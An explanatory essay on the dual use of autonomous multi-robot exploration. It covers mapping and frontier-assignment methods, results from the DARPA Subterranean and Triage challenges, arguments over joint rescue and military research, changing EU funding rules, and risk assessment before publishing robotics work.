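# Dual use of autonomous multi-robot exploration: from disaster response and mapping to the battlefield

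## How teams of robots explore and map unknown places

Multi-robot exploration is a branch of robotics in which several robots divide up an unknown space, map it and report what they find, with little human direction. A team usually combines uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) with uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) on wheels, tracks or legs. Engineers build these teams for places that people cannot reach or should not enter unprepared, such as collapsed mines, cave systems and buildings after an earthquake. Rescuers can use a good map with people marked on it to see which passages are open and where survivors are, and an army can use the same map to see who is in a building before its soldiers enter.

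People disagree about what the makers and funders of these robot teams should do about that overlap. Some think they should develop the robots for rescuers and soldiers together. Others would keep the research open but assess its risks, and still others would refuse military work.

People do not always mean the same thing by "dual use". *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory office of Congress, which used it in the 1990s for technologies that were behind weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. In arms control and export control, it now commonly means technology with both civilian and military uses. Righetti, a roboticist, and Boulanin, an arms control researcher, prefer a wider definition that covers any technology whose main purpose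 is good, or at least not bad, and which has a second, potentially harmful use that its developers did not intend.

Which cases count as dual use depends on the definition. If army medics use a civilian mapping robot to find their wounded, the narrow definition covers it because the use is military, even if nobody is harmed. A burglar who surveys a warehouse with the same robot falls only under the wide definition. The debate over robot teams is mostly about armies, so it mostly involves the narrow definition, but militias and criminals can also buy drones and download software, and worries about them involve the wide one.

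### The exploration cycle

An exploring team repeats one cycle until it runs out of unexplored space, time or battery. Much of the public record on how the cycle works outside the laboratory comes from the Subterranean Challenge (SubT), an underground contest that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran until 2021.

The cycle starts with sensing. Most exploring robots carry cameras, an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation, and a lidar, which measures distances in many directions at once by timing the return of laser pulses. Mapping software commonly divides the surroundings into small cells and stores the probability that each cell contains something solid. A beam that stops at a wall raises the probability for the cell where it stopped and lowers it for every cell it passed through. Cells that no beam has reached stay at 0.5, meaning "unknown".

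*An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such grid on a drone of Team CoSTAR, a SubT team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The grid moved with the drone and measured 40 by 40 metres and 6 metres high, divided into 76,800 half-metre cells. The software distinguished unknown cells from free ones so that the drone would not fly into unmapped space merely because no obstacle had been detected there yet.

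To add a scan to the map, the software needs the robot's position, but there is no satellite signal underground to provide it. The robot therefore has to build the map and work out its own position in it at the same time, a task called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). The software on CoSTAR's ground robots aligned each new lidar scan with the previous one and then with a stored piece of the recent map. It used the shift and rotation that fit best to estimate how the robot had moved. Small errors add up, so the estimate drifts over a long tunnel. If the robot returns to a place already on the map, the software can measure the accumulated error and spread a correction along the whole path.

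Any single sensor can fail to track a robot's movement. Smoke blocks a camera's view, and in a long smooth tunnel every lidar scan looks the same. CoSTAR therefore ran several estimates of movement in parallel, using lidar, ordinary and thermal cameras, radar, wheels and leg contacts. A supervising program checked the quality of each estimate, restarted any that malfunctioned and combined the rest.

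A team of robots has to merge its maps into one. The SubT robots worked out their starting positions from markers on a gate at the course entrance, so they all used the same coordinate system. From then on, software at the base station can search for places that appear in two robots' maps, treat each match as a constraint, and adjust all the estimated paths to fit the constraints as closely as possible. False matches cause serious errors because they join two maps at the wrong place.

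Team CERBERUS, which won the contest, had trouble merging its robots' maps in the final. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) explains that the merging software relied mainly on camera images. The entrance to one part of the course had bare surfaces with no texture to match, and most of the image matches there were wrong. The merged map came out skewed and the computation grew too heavy, so the team's supervisor relied for most purposes on the individual robots' position estimates instead.

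Once there is a map, the software can look for frontiers, the boundaries between mapped free space and space no robot has yet seen. This is simple on a grid of cells, where the program lists every free cell that touches an unknown one and groups neighbours into clusters. Exploration ends when no robot can reach any remaining frontier. Several SubT finalists steered their robots by frontiers. One of them, CSIRO Data61, from Australia's national science agency, picked the most informative frontier, which requires a way to measure information.

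### Which robot goes where

The usual measure is entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. For a cell with probability p of being occupied, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An unknown cell, with p = 0.5, has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, like a coin toss. At p = 0.9 the figure is 0.47 bits and at p = 0.99 it is 0.08. A cell that is certainly free or certainly occupied has none. If one treats the cells as independent of each other, the entropy of a map is the sum over its cells, so the grid on CoSTAR's drone would hold 76,800 bits before the first scan. Information gain is the expected fall in that sum from visiting a place:

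information gain = H(map now) − expected H(map after the visit)

The gain is an expected value because nobody knows in advance what lies behind a frontier. A planner can estimate it by tracing simulated sensor beams from the frontier into unknown space and counting the cells they would reach. A gain of 20 bits means, roughly, that a robot at the frontier could determine the state of 20 unknown cells.

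Travel uses up time and battery, so the planner subtracts it:

net gain = information gain − (cost per metre × distance)

In an example with two robots and two frontiers, each metre of travel counts as a loss of 1 bit. Frontier 1 offers 20 bits and frontier 2 offers 30. Robot A is 5 metres from frontier 1 and 10 from frontier 2. Robot B is 12 metres from frontier 1 and 6 from frontier 2.

| | Frontier 1 (20 bits) | Frontier 2 (30 bits) |
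|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 20 − 5 = 15 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Robot B | 20 − 12 = 8 | 30 − 6 = 24 |

If each robot applies the rule independently, both head for frontier 2. The team gains the 30 bits there only once but makes two journeys, so the joint net gain is 30 − 10 − 6 = 14 bits. That is less than the 24 bits it would net if A stood still and B went alone. If the robots coordinate, A takes frontier 1 and B takes frontier 2, for a joint net gain of 15 + 24 = 39 bits.

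Planners often reach that division by assigning frontiers one at a time. Here, the planner picks the best pairing in the table, robot B with frontier 2, then sets that frontier's remaining gain to zero and recalculates. For robot A, frontier 2 is now worth 0 − 10 = −10 bits and frontier 1 is still worth 15, so A goes to frontier 1. This method is fast, but in larger teams it can miss the best division.

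The outcome also depends on how heavily the engineers penalise travel. With a penalty above 2 bits per metre, A would choose the nearer frontier 1 on its own, and the two robots would not need to coordinate. Distance is only a rough measure of how hard a route is to travel on bad ground. In a preliminary run at SubT, one CERBERUS robot's exploration planner chose a route up a short flight of stairs, but the robot's navigation planner, on cautious settings, would not produce a path there, so a person had to step in.

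### Radio, detection and the human supervisor

All of this coordination requires the robots to exchange data, but rock and concrete block radio, so SubT teams brought their own networks. Ground robots dropped small relays as they advanced, which passed messages from one to the next. CERBERUS also parked a wheeled robot with a directional antenna where the course branched into its three parts.

CoSTAR programmed its robots to keep working without contact beyond the last relay, then return to the network or a meeting point to hand over their data. The CERBERUS supervisor set a limit on how long robots could explore out of range before they had to turn back. In the final, this limit was between 5 and 13 minutes, and a whole trip could last twice as long because of the return. Tranzatto and colleagues believe these short trips worked better than long ones because the supervisor could look at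 each robot's findings and give it a new task. The short trips also gave the supervisor more work.

Deciding how often a robot should return for contact means weighing information against distance, as in choosing a frontier. For robots A and B, a message that prevents the wasted journey is worth 25 bits, the difference between 39 and 14. At 1 bit per metre, that justifies a combined detour of up to 25 metres to exchange it. The planner in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2026) is built around this trade-off. At scheduled moments, each robot estimates how far it would have to go to reach a spot where it can communicate and how much it could explore along the way, and makes the trip only if it is worthwhile. In simulated environments of various sizes and shapes, this cut total exploration time by up to 23% compared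 with existing strategies for teams with poor communication. The planner in *RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration* (2026) predicts signal strength across the map and chooses where to transmit by weighing the distance a robot must backtrack against the data it could pass on.

While the robots move, other software searches their sensor data for what the mission needs to find. Several SubT teams used neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, Bluetooth or wifi signals to find phones, and gas sensors to find gas-filled rooms. The software calculates an object's position on the map from the robot's position and the object's direction and distance from the robot, so any error in the robot's position also shifts the object's.

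A person then reviews the finding. In the SubT final, the CERBERUS supervisor worked at one computer with two screens. Each new detection triggered a sound and brought up a photograph with a box around the object. The supervisor could accept the detection, reject it or correct the label, and then decide whether to submit it. A second display showed the merged map with the last known position of every robot. From there the supervisor gave the robots general orders to explore on their own, stay inside an area, start again from a particular frontier or come home. Only one robot at a time could send live images, which saved bandwidth and kept the supervisor's attention on one machine.

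Tranzatto and colleagues call this arrangement supervised autonomy. In CERBERUS, the winning team, a human supervisor decided which robot went where, sending one to the cave and another to the tunnel. Each robot relied on its own sensor data and the supervisor's orders, without using the other robots' findings. The robots' autonomy was mostly in choosing frontiers within their own areas, walking there without falling, and finding the way back.

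### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA created the SubT contest in 2017 with "military and civilian first responders" in mind, according to DARPA's *SubT*. The contest ran for three years, cost $82 million and drew more than 300 competitors in 20 teams from 11 countries. Some teams competed only in simulation. The others ran real robots, first through mine tunnels in August 2019 and then through a multi-storey underground structure in February 2020. DARPA cancelled a cave round planned for August 2020. The final, in September 2021, combined tunnel, urban and cave sections on one course in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky.

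Eight teams brought robots to the final. Each had 60 minutes to find 40 objects on a course that no team had seen in that form. The objects included mannequins standing in for survivors, phones, backpacks, helmets, ropes and rooms full of gas. A team earned one point for each report that gave the right kind of object and a location within 5 metres of its true position. Each team could submit only 45 reports, a limit DARPA set to discourage guessing. Up to four people could help set up the robots in the half hour before the start. After that, only one supervisor could manage them.

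CERBERUS, a partnership of universities and companies in Europe and the United States, tied with CSIRO Data61 at 23 points. Under the rules, the team that had scored its last point earlier won the tie. CERBERUS had scored with more than a minute left and CSIRO Data61 with less than 30 seconds left, so CERBERUS took the $2 million prize. MARBLE scored 18 points, Explorer 17 and CoSTAR 13, and the last three teams scored a combined 11. The average score was about 13 objects out of 40.

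A lot went wrong even in the winning run, according to CERBERUS's own figures. The team used all 45 of its reports, and 22 of them earned no points, although a person had looked at each one before sending it. Two of its four legged robots operated for only about a third of their time on the course. A badly set threshold caused one robot to send 30 carbon dioxide alarms within five minutes, and the team went 18 minutes without a point while the supervisor dealt with the backlog and the other robots. The only drone the team launched flew up into the space above the starting area instead of into the cave, and a safety pilot had to land it.

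CoSTAR did worse, although it had won the urban round in 2020. In its first preliminary run, a camera failure disabled object detection, and the robots scored only one point despite covering 2.29 kilometres. The second preliminary run went to plan, and CoSTAR found 11 of 20 objects in half an hour, more than any other team. Even then, one legged robot fell soon after leaving radio range, with 22 detection messages still unsent. Another robot walked up to it, collected data and relayed 10 of the messages to the base. A wheeled robot and a drone got stuck. In the prize run, devices in the robots' own locomotion systems failed, and the team could not deploy as planned. It covered 1.05 kilometres in an hour, compared with 1.63 kilometres in half an hour the day before, and finished fifth.

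Agha and colleagues attribute these failures to insufficient hardware integration, after pandemic restrictions shut the team out of its laboratory. That may well be right about CoSTAR, and the autonomy software was not at fault in the prize run. But the team had run more than 150 field tests at 27 sites before and during the contest, and CERBERUS, which tested monthly, also lost robots, including one that caught a foot in a railway track. In 2021, a robot team of this kind needed specialists standing by and could still lose half its machines in an hour.

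### Results from 2025 and 2026

In DARPA's next contest for robot teams, the Triage Challenge, robots must find injured people rather than objects and judge who needs help first. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage* (2025) describes a division of labour typical of the entrants. Drones first explore the area to find casualties and provide an overhead view. Ground robots then approach each person to measure vital signs, look for wounds and test alertness, and the system combines the findings for human responders.

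The scores in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* suggest that the robots have become more dependable. In 2024, six of the eleven teams with physical robots scored nothing in at least two of their three runs. In 2025 DARPA made the courses harder, with darkness, moving obstacles and rough ground, but seven of nine teams still met the minimum standard in both scenarios. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because three of the weakest teams of 2024 were no longer competing and the scoring had changed.

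The rules for the final, in November 2026, required more autonomy than SubT had. According to DARPA's *systems competition*, the robots first had to search an area for casualties autonomously in a 15-minute scenario. Casualties found early counted for more, and every false alarm lowered the score. Teams that passed this and further fully autonomous tests could go on to work alongside medics. In that stage, a quarter of the score depended on how quickly the machines located casualties, another quarter on how quickly casualties were first assessed, and the rest on treatment and evacuation. A team earned a bonus if its machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time, so a person could occasionally take over without losing the bonus.

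RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the DARPA Triage Challenge after coming third in 2024 and second in 2025. Violante (2026) reported in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the final simulated an open-air market just hit by a tornado, with 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and cellars, some were slumped in cars, and others wandered about asking for help. RoboScout won the $1.5 million prize using custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. First place shows only that RoboScout did better than its rivals, and a rescue service would also want to know how many of the 54 casualties the robots missed.

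The contest has also changed who receives the robots' findings, which at SubT went to a specialist at a base station. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, US Army medics worked alongside the team's robots in a separate trial in 2025. The trial was the first of its kind, and DARPA admitted four teams. The medics used a mobile phone to follow the casualties that the drones had detected. The Spots carried loudspeakers and microphones so that they could call out.

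Exploration researchers have meanwhile worked on removing the need for a central human dispatcher. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration with Probabilistic Peer Intent and Multi-hop Plan Propagation* (2026), three robots explored two unfamiliar indoor arenas and divided the work among themselves, a job that the CERBERUS supervisor did by hand in 2021. Each robot keeps a probabilistic estimate of where its teammates intend to go. The robots also relay each other's plans, so a plan can reach a robot outside the sender's radio range.

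Drones have also become fast at exploring. In *Enhancing Multi-Robot Exploration Using Probabilistic Frontier Prioritization with Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a group of drones, each running SLAM on board, covered 95% of a space 18 metres wide, 36 metres long and 3 metres high in 77, 83 and 85 seconds over three trials. The method sorts frontiers into clusters, and the drones largely kept to their own clusters despite sensor noise and patchy radio contact. However, the test space had few features and was far smaller than the SubT course, which ran for about 900 metres through stairs, rubble and narrow passages. Limited radio range also remains a problem. In simulations of a dense forest with radio range limited to 10 or 20 metres, the planner that the method builds on had exploration times that varied widely from run to run.

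Rescue services are some way behind the contests and laboratories. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security described a trial in El Paso, Texas, in which first responders assessed equipment already on the market. They tested radios that form their own network, much like the relays at SubT, and one four-legged robot built on Spot (Newsroom America, *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach*, 2026). The robot carries cameras and an arm, can be fitted with environmental sensors, and enters hazardous areas under remote control. The department eventually wants increasingly autonomous systems. One trial can't show what fire brigades and bomb squads own in general, but the responders in El Paso were testing a single robot steered by a person, five years after eight teams had sent groups of partly autonomous robots into the cavern at Louisville.

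## The case for developing rescue and military robots together

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded six of the eight teams in the SubT final at Louisville, and those six took the first six places. The two self-funded teams scored two points each. People who want rescue and military robots developed together consider military funding sensible because, in their view, firefighters and soldiers need much the same machine and armies have the money to pay for the research.

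DARPA said the contest aimed to "better equip warfighters and first responders" to explore underground places too dangerous, dark or deep for people. Timothy Chung, who managed the programme, said that in "active combat operations or disaster response", both groups have little time and face difficult terrain, unstable structures, severe limits on communication and large areas to cover.

Chung's list is hard to dispute as a description of the surroundings, since concrete blocks a radio signal whoever is sending it. But it leaves out the people inside. Trapped miners want the robot to find them, while an armed opponent will hide from it, jam it or shoot it. The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also did not always give the two groups of users equal prominence. The headline of its news story on the final, the US Department of War's *DARPA Hosts Subterranean Challenge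 to Benefit Warfighters*, mentions only soldiers, although the first sentence mentions both groups.

### Three military projects with civilian forerunners

In *Dual Use Security Robotics* (2023), De Cubber, Le Flécher and colleagues, engineers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, draw on their own work to argue for developing rescue and military robots together. They compare civilian robots with military ones that do similar jobs. A robot that guards a factory resembles one that guards an army camp, and a search and rescue robot that looks for survivors resembles a reconnaissance and target acquisition robot that looks for intruders and enemies. They also describe three European defence projects that grew out of civilian ones.

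AIDED, which ran from 2021 to 2023, built a team of robots to find mines and improvised bombs. Two ground robots carried metal detectors, and one of them also had a laser sensor to make detection more accurate. A drone carried ground-penetrating radar, because many newer devices contain little or no metal. Planning software divided the work among the robots so that their tasks did not conflict. Many of the components came from TIRAMISU, an EU project on humanitarian demining. TIRAMISU first narrowed down the suspect area and then brought detectors in close. AIDED had to be faster for military use, so its robots all searched at once.

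iMUGS, which ran from 2020 to 2023, developed a common software architecture so that ground robots could work as a team on reconnaissance, casualty evacuation and resupply. In a trial with Belgian soldiers, set in an urban battle, three scouting robots and five delivery robots helped bring ammunition to troops. A planner in a command vehicle assigned the tasks while the radio link held. When the link failed, the robots planned for themselves, using their own sensors and whatever nearby teammates could tell them. SubT teams had to solve the same problem beyond their last relay. The architecture was a further development of one from ICARUS, an EU search and rescue project. The robots met all the technical requirements, but the soldiers had to change their procedures and tactics to use them.

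CUGS began in 2023 and was due to end in October 2026. It covers combat vehicles, including weapons. The Belgian engineers worked on navigation: judging which ground a vehicle can cross, using maps made earlier by drones or satellites, and coordinating several vehicles without a command post, since an army may want radio silence. Their work on crossable ground goes back to ICARUS and ViewFinder, a project on robots for crisis management. The mapping work also started in search and rescue.

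De Cubber and colleagues conclude that developments in each field influence the other. In all three of their cases, technology moved from civilian research to the military. This is good evidence of influence in that direction, but they give no example of a rescue service benefiting from military work. Supporters usually point to the United States for such benefits to civilians. Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, credit DARPA's earlier contests for driverless vehicles with major advances in civilian self-driving cars, although carmakers had millions of potential customers for those advances.

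### The market argument

Supporters say that rescue services buy too few robots to pay for inventing them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robot team costs €30 million to develop and that rescue services will buy 100 of them. Each one then has to carry €300,000 of development cost. If armies buy another 900 of the same model, the figure falls to €30,000. The saving depends on how much of the work the two groups really share:

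development cost per rescue team = shared cost ÷ (rescue sales + military sales) + rescue-only cost ÷ rescue sales

If only half of the €30 million is spent on shared parts, each rescue team pays €15,000 in shared costs and €150,000 in its own costs, or €165,000 in total. That is still much cheaper than developing robots alone, but the saving is only half of what was promised.

There is little evidence on whether the rescue market is too small. The European Commission's *White Paper on options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024) comes closest to supporting the claim. The Commission wrote that dual-use innovations in Europe often fail commercially, partly because they lack first customers, "especially in the public sector". But it was discussing dual-use technology in general and gave no figures for fire brigades or civil protection. Armies are public customers too,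 so the remark is not obviously a reason to rely on them. The Commission also noted that defence technology increasingly starts in civilian industry, where private investment is higher and development is faster. Rescue robots might therefore get cheaper parts from mining or industrial inspection without an army's help.

The SubT results are ambiguous on this point. DARPA-funded teams did better in the contest for physical robots, but this may be because DARPA chose to fund the strongest teams. In the simulated contest, where teams needed only software, self-funded teams took the first three places, and the winner, Dynamo, was one person. Writing exploration software seems to need much less outside money than building robots that can use it in a cave, although DARPA still paid for the simulated course and the prizes.

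### Danger, civilians and defence

The best-supported argument is that robots keep people out of danger. De Cubber and colleagues attribute around half of all soldiers' deaths in action to improvised bombs. Arkin and Sukhatme write that bomb disposal robots are widely accepted to have saved many lives, though they give no number. Technicians mostly steered those robots one at a time. A robot team that explores by itself would bring the same benefit only if it were reliable enough that nobody had to go in after it, and even the best competitors at SubT lost robots.

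Arkin and Sukhatme list military advantages of autonomy besides safety, including that one soldier can do the work of many, and can see and strike further. They also mention that needing fewer soldiers helps a government avoid conscription. Supporters see that as a benefit, but a government that risks fewer of its own citizens may also find it easier to go to war. How much weight to give each side is a moral and political question that data on robot performance can't settle.

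Supporters also argue that an army that knows an area better can spare the civilians in it. This assumes that the robots can distinguish civilians from fighters, and that commanders will use what they learn to hold fire more often than to find new targets. Both premises are empirical and weakly supported. The SubT robots looked for mannequins, phones and backpacks, none of which shows whether a person is a fighter. The contest gave teams no reason to make that distinction, because rescuers help whoever they find. Arkin and Sukhatme want the defence department to keep funding autonomy, but they list protecting noncombatants among the concerns that remain unaddressed. Demining offers a more direct benefit, because mines keep killing civilians, especially children, long after a war. If AIDED's methods returned to humanitarian work, they could save some of those lives.

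In Europe, the argument with the most political force is that democracies under attack need this technology. The European Parliament and Council of the EU make it in the opening recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), where they cite Russia's war against Ukraine and the military threat it poses to EU members, and conclude that "extraordinary measures are justified and necessary". Russia's invasion is a fact, but the likelihood of an attack on an EU country is a matter of judgement, and armies would have to test whether exploring robots would help to repel one. Most people accept the argument's moral premise, that a democracy may arm itself against an aggressor.

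Someone who accepts all of this could still ask why the money should come from a civilian research programme when the EU already has a European Defence Fund. The lawmakers answered that existing programmes, including that fund, lack the necessary scale, flexibility and speed. That, too, is an empirical claim, and it is more about how the EU distributes money than about robots. The argument also works best if the technology stays with the democracies. The regulation limits its new defence investments to companies in the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries, but that does not stop an adversary from reading published research.

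### Who decides what the robots are for

The main objection to a shared programme is that the partner with more money will set the research agenda. This could happen in demining, even though both sides want to find mines. Humanitarian deminers can take their time, but they have to clear nearly 100% of the mines because people will live on the land. An army that needs a way through a minefield wants it quickly and will tolerate some error. When the AIDED engineers adapted TIRAMISU, they made it faster, which was the right choice for an army. A shared programme would have to decide whether to spend its money on speed or on finding the last few mines.

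The Commission described the same difficulty in its white paper. It expected "very few cases" in which engineers could design a product for both markets from the start without hurting its sales in one of them, because the two sectors usually have quite different requirements. This assessment is somewhat more convincing because the Commission was looking for ways to bring civilian and defence research closer together.

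Military partners can also change how researchers work. René Repasi, a German member of the European Parliament, told the news service Science|Business that dual-use projects could bring confidentiality requirements, more bureaucracy and limits on researchers from outside the EU. Such limits would complicate partnerships like the one between European and American institutions that won SubT.

One good reply from supporters is that military funders have often asked for exactly what rescuers want. DARPA awarded points at SubT for finding survivors and gas, and it set the final of its Triage Challenge in the aftermath of a tornado. This helps rescuers as long as DARPA, which decides the tasks, keeps choosing ones like these.

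The other reply is to share the results and keep the budgets apart. ICARUS and TIRAMISU were civilian projects, and defence projects later built on their work with defence money. ICARUS did not need military approval for its search and rescue goals. This largely answers the objection, but it supports civilian research followed by military adaptation, which is less than the joint programme many supporters want. A truly joint programme would need to give rescuers real power over its requirements. The iMUGS engineers consulted only military users during the design, though they did so at every step.

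### How European funding rules have changed

For years, the EU funded civilian and defence research separately. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, started with an "exclusive focus on civil applications". In 2018 the Commission had proposed that research focus on civilian uses but not exclusively, and the Parliament and the member governments tightened the rule. The programme could fund a rescue drone that an army might later buy, but not a proposal that included a defence application. Defence research had to go to the European Defence Fund, which funds only defence work.

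In its 2024 white paper, the Commission put forward three options. The EU could keep the rule and make better use of civil research results in defence and vice versa, drop the word "exclusive" in selected parts of the next programme, or create a separate fund for dual-use research. The Commission warned that a separate fund would add complexity and might duplicate existing work.

The regulation of December 2025 made an exception within the current programme, Horizon Europe, for the Accelerator of the European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds start-ups and other small companies. The Accelerator may now support work with potential dual-use applications "while advancing civilian application use", and its scheme for larger investments may support critical defence technologies. The Commission has to monitor how the exception is used. The rest of Horizon Europe remains civil-only, so universities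 that wanted to use its money to build a successor to ICARUS would still have to leave out any military application.

The first money followed in June 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026), companies with dual-use products, including robots, can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million as well as investment. A separate €100 million call is open to defence companies, including drone makers, and is the first EU programme to buy shares in such companies directly. *Dual use and defence technologies*, a Danish agency's guide for applicants, adds that a dual-use company must show a credible market in both the civilian and the defence sector. This condition is hard to reconcile with the market argument, because a company that wants the money because fire brigades buy too little would have to find other civilian customers or show that fire brigades are a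 credible market.

In October 2026 the European Parliament voted 536 to 101 to approve AGILE, a €115 million programme of fast grants for small defence companies. AGILE will also support projects that adapt civilian technology for defence (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026). Member governments still had to give final approval.

The larger change would come with the next Horizon Europe, planned for 2028 to 2034, for which the Commission has proposed €175 billion. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said in July 2025 that the whole programme would be open to dual use by default. She called the division between civilian and defence applications "very often artificial" (Greenacre, 2025, *Horizon Europe will be 'dual use by default,' Zaharieva says*). Member governments accepted much of this in June 2026. The Council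 of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) makes "dual-use by design" a principle for the whole programme and lets the EIC support defence-focused innovation up to a spending cap. Two years earlier, the Commission had thought very few products would suit design for both uses.

Universities have objected, mostly to the breadth of the plan. The European University Association, EUA (2026), warns that allowing dual-use work throughout the programme could erode its civilian character. It would prefer to limit this work to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards, and it opposes defence-only projects in the EIC. ERA Portal Austria (2026) reports that The Guild, a network of research universities, wants dual-use research to remain a carefully governed exception and defence research to stay outside the programme.

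Repasi is now one of two members steering the programme through the European Parliament, alongside Christian Ehler, who has voiced similar concerns about dual-use research. On 10 November 2026 the responsible committee backed a larger budget of €200 billion and warned against eroding the EIC's independence, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The full Parliament still has to approve that position, and talks with the member governments can start only once those governments agree on the overall level of funding.

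## The case for keeping research open but assessing its risks

The dispute over Horizon Europe is about which research to fund, but roboticists also have to decide what to do with their results. Righetti and Boulanin argued in the *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* in December 2025 that roboticists should keep publishing papers, code and designs, but should first consider how others could misuse them and hold back the riskiest material.

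They start from how much robotics gains from openness. A laboratory that downloads working flight software does not have to write its own, and it can check another laboratory's result by running the same code. In an opinion piece for IEEE Spectrum, they wrote that losing open resources such as the Robot Operating System (ROS), a shared collection of software for building robots, would be "devastating" to the field. But free software also saves armies and militias work, and both have already used civilian drone software in war. Cheap commercial drones, spare parts and 3D printers supply much of the rest of what they need.

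Biological and nuclear weapons, by contrast, take resources that few besides governments have. The two authors therefore think misuse of open research is more likely to cause harm in robotics than in biology or nuclear physics. They may be right, but a home-made armed drone would kill far fewer people than an engineered pathogen could, so robotics is not necessarily more dangerous overall. Either way, they are right that roboticists lack guidance. Nuclear and biological researchers have rules on what they may study, where they may do it and sometimes what they may publish. Roboticists have no such rules of their own and little advice, and most technical universities do not teach them about dual use.

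Righetti and Boulanin also describe a security problem. Anyone can search public code for weaknesses or try to plant one, as unknown attackers did with XZ Utils, a program distributed with the Linux operating system. Most ROS users admit they invest too little in security, and a hacker who found a flaw in a rescue team's software might take control of its robots. But the remedy is better security practice, and Righetti and Boulanin think closing research indiscriminately would do great damage.

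### How likely and how harmful

Righetti and Boulanin borrow their method from risk management. Researchers work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, then decide whether they can tolerate the risk and how to reduce it.

The likelihood of misuse depends on the kind of work, its maturity and how it is released. Research on swarms offers more to a malicious user than research on surgical robots. Turning a theoretical paper into a working system takes much more effort than running finished software. An open repository gives people code they can change, while a compiled library may expose only a few functions, and a paywall keeps some readers out. Poor documentation can prevent even experts from using what is released. Misuse will probably become easier as roboticists publish general-purpose learned models that work on many kinds of robot, since these need less engineering.

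Researchers judge harm by asking who or what would suffer, whether the damage would be a single local event or recur over a wide area, and whether the misuse would cause it directly or through later steps. Robots that explore mostly do harm indirectly, for example when someone uses their map of a building to plan an attack.

The authors then show a common tool, a matrix that rates likelihood and harm from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

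| | Low harm (1) | Medium harm (2) | High harm (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
| Medium likelihood (2) | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| High likelihood (3) | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

Suppose a laboratory uses the matrix on two pieces of its own work. One is a theory paper on dividing up frontiers among robots, with proofs and simulations but no code. The other is a software package that lets a team of commercial drones explore and map a building. The laboratory has tested it on real drones, written a good manual and put everything in an open repository. Its assessment might look like this:

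| Judgement | Theory paper | Drone package |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Team coordination, useful to armies | Team coordination, useful to armies |
| Maturity | Proofs and simulations only | Works on real drones |
| Form of release | Open paper for specialists | Open code with a manual |
| **Likelihood** | **1** | **3** |
| Who could suffer | People whom an attacker locates | People whom an attacker locates |
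| Extent | Many places, repeatedly | Many places, repeatedly |
| Directness | Indirect, through use of the map | Indirect, through use of the map |
| **Harm** | **2** | **2** |
| **Score** | **1 × 2 = 2** | **3 × 2 = 6** |

Harm is the same in both columns because it refers to what a finished system could do. The theory paper's likelihood is already lower because of its distance from a finished system, and lowering its harm as well would count that distance twice.

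Other assessors could reasonably choose different numbers. Someone who expects an army to pick targets from the map would rate harm at 3, giving the paper a score of 3 and the package 9. Because the SubT teams lost many robots even with specialists standing by, someone else might doubt that a download is enough and rate the package's likelihood at 2, giving it a score of 4 if harm is rated 2. The package is riskier than the paper under all these choices, but its score ranges from 4 to 9. The matrix is therefore more useful for ranking projects than for deciding what a laboratory should do about any one of them.

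A mistake in the published figure makes this worse. Its key defines 1–3 as low risk, 4–6 as medium and 6–9 as high. A score of 3 is therefore low in the key but medium in the cells, and a score of 6 is both medium and high in the key. Four of the nine cells have one of these scores. The drone package scores 6, so the medium band would call for measures to reduce the risk, and the high band for action to "drastically reduce or avoid" it. The choice of band could decide whether a laboratory adds a licence or doesn't publish, and one eager to publish could pick the milder reading. Laboratories should settle the bands before scoring anything. The easiest way is to follow the cells, which consistently treat 1–2 as low, 3–4 as medium and 6–9 as high.

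Multiplying the ratings also assumes that high harm is three times as bad as low harm. A rare massacre and a frequent nuisance therefore both score 3, although few people would consider them equally serious.

The score leaves out the benefits, which Righetti and Boulanin want researchers to weigh separately. One benefit of the drone package is that it might help a rescue team find survivors. Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that this weighing is partly subjective, and recommend including people with different views and explaining the result publicly. They also write that military use is not necessarily misuse. A Ukrainian officer and a pacifist could agree on every fact about the package and still disagree about its harm. Righetti and Boulanin's list of factors omits whether similar software is already free to download, in which case another package adds little risk.

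### Options between open and closed

After scoring a project's risks, researchers can accept them and publish, avoid them by pausing or not publishing, mitigate them, or transfer them. Transferring here means warning colleagues, governments or other decision makers, which helps only if someone acts on the warning.

To reduce the risks of their work, researchers can cut problematic details from a paper, release a version of the software with fewer functions, or protect people's data with differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can pick out an individual. They can release a project in stages and watch for misuse in between, or use gating, which admits only users who identify themselves and accept conditions. They can also build in safeguards such as geofencing, which stops a drone from leaving a set area, ban certain uses in the licence, or lobby governments for rules.

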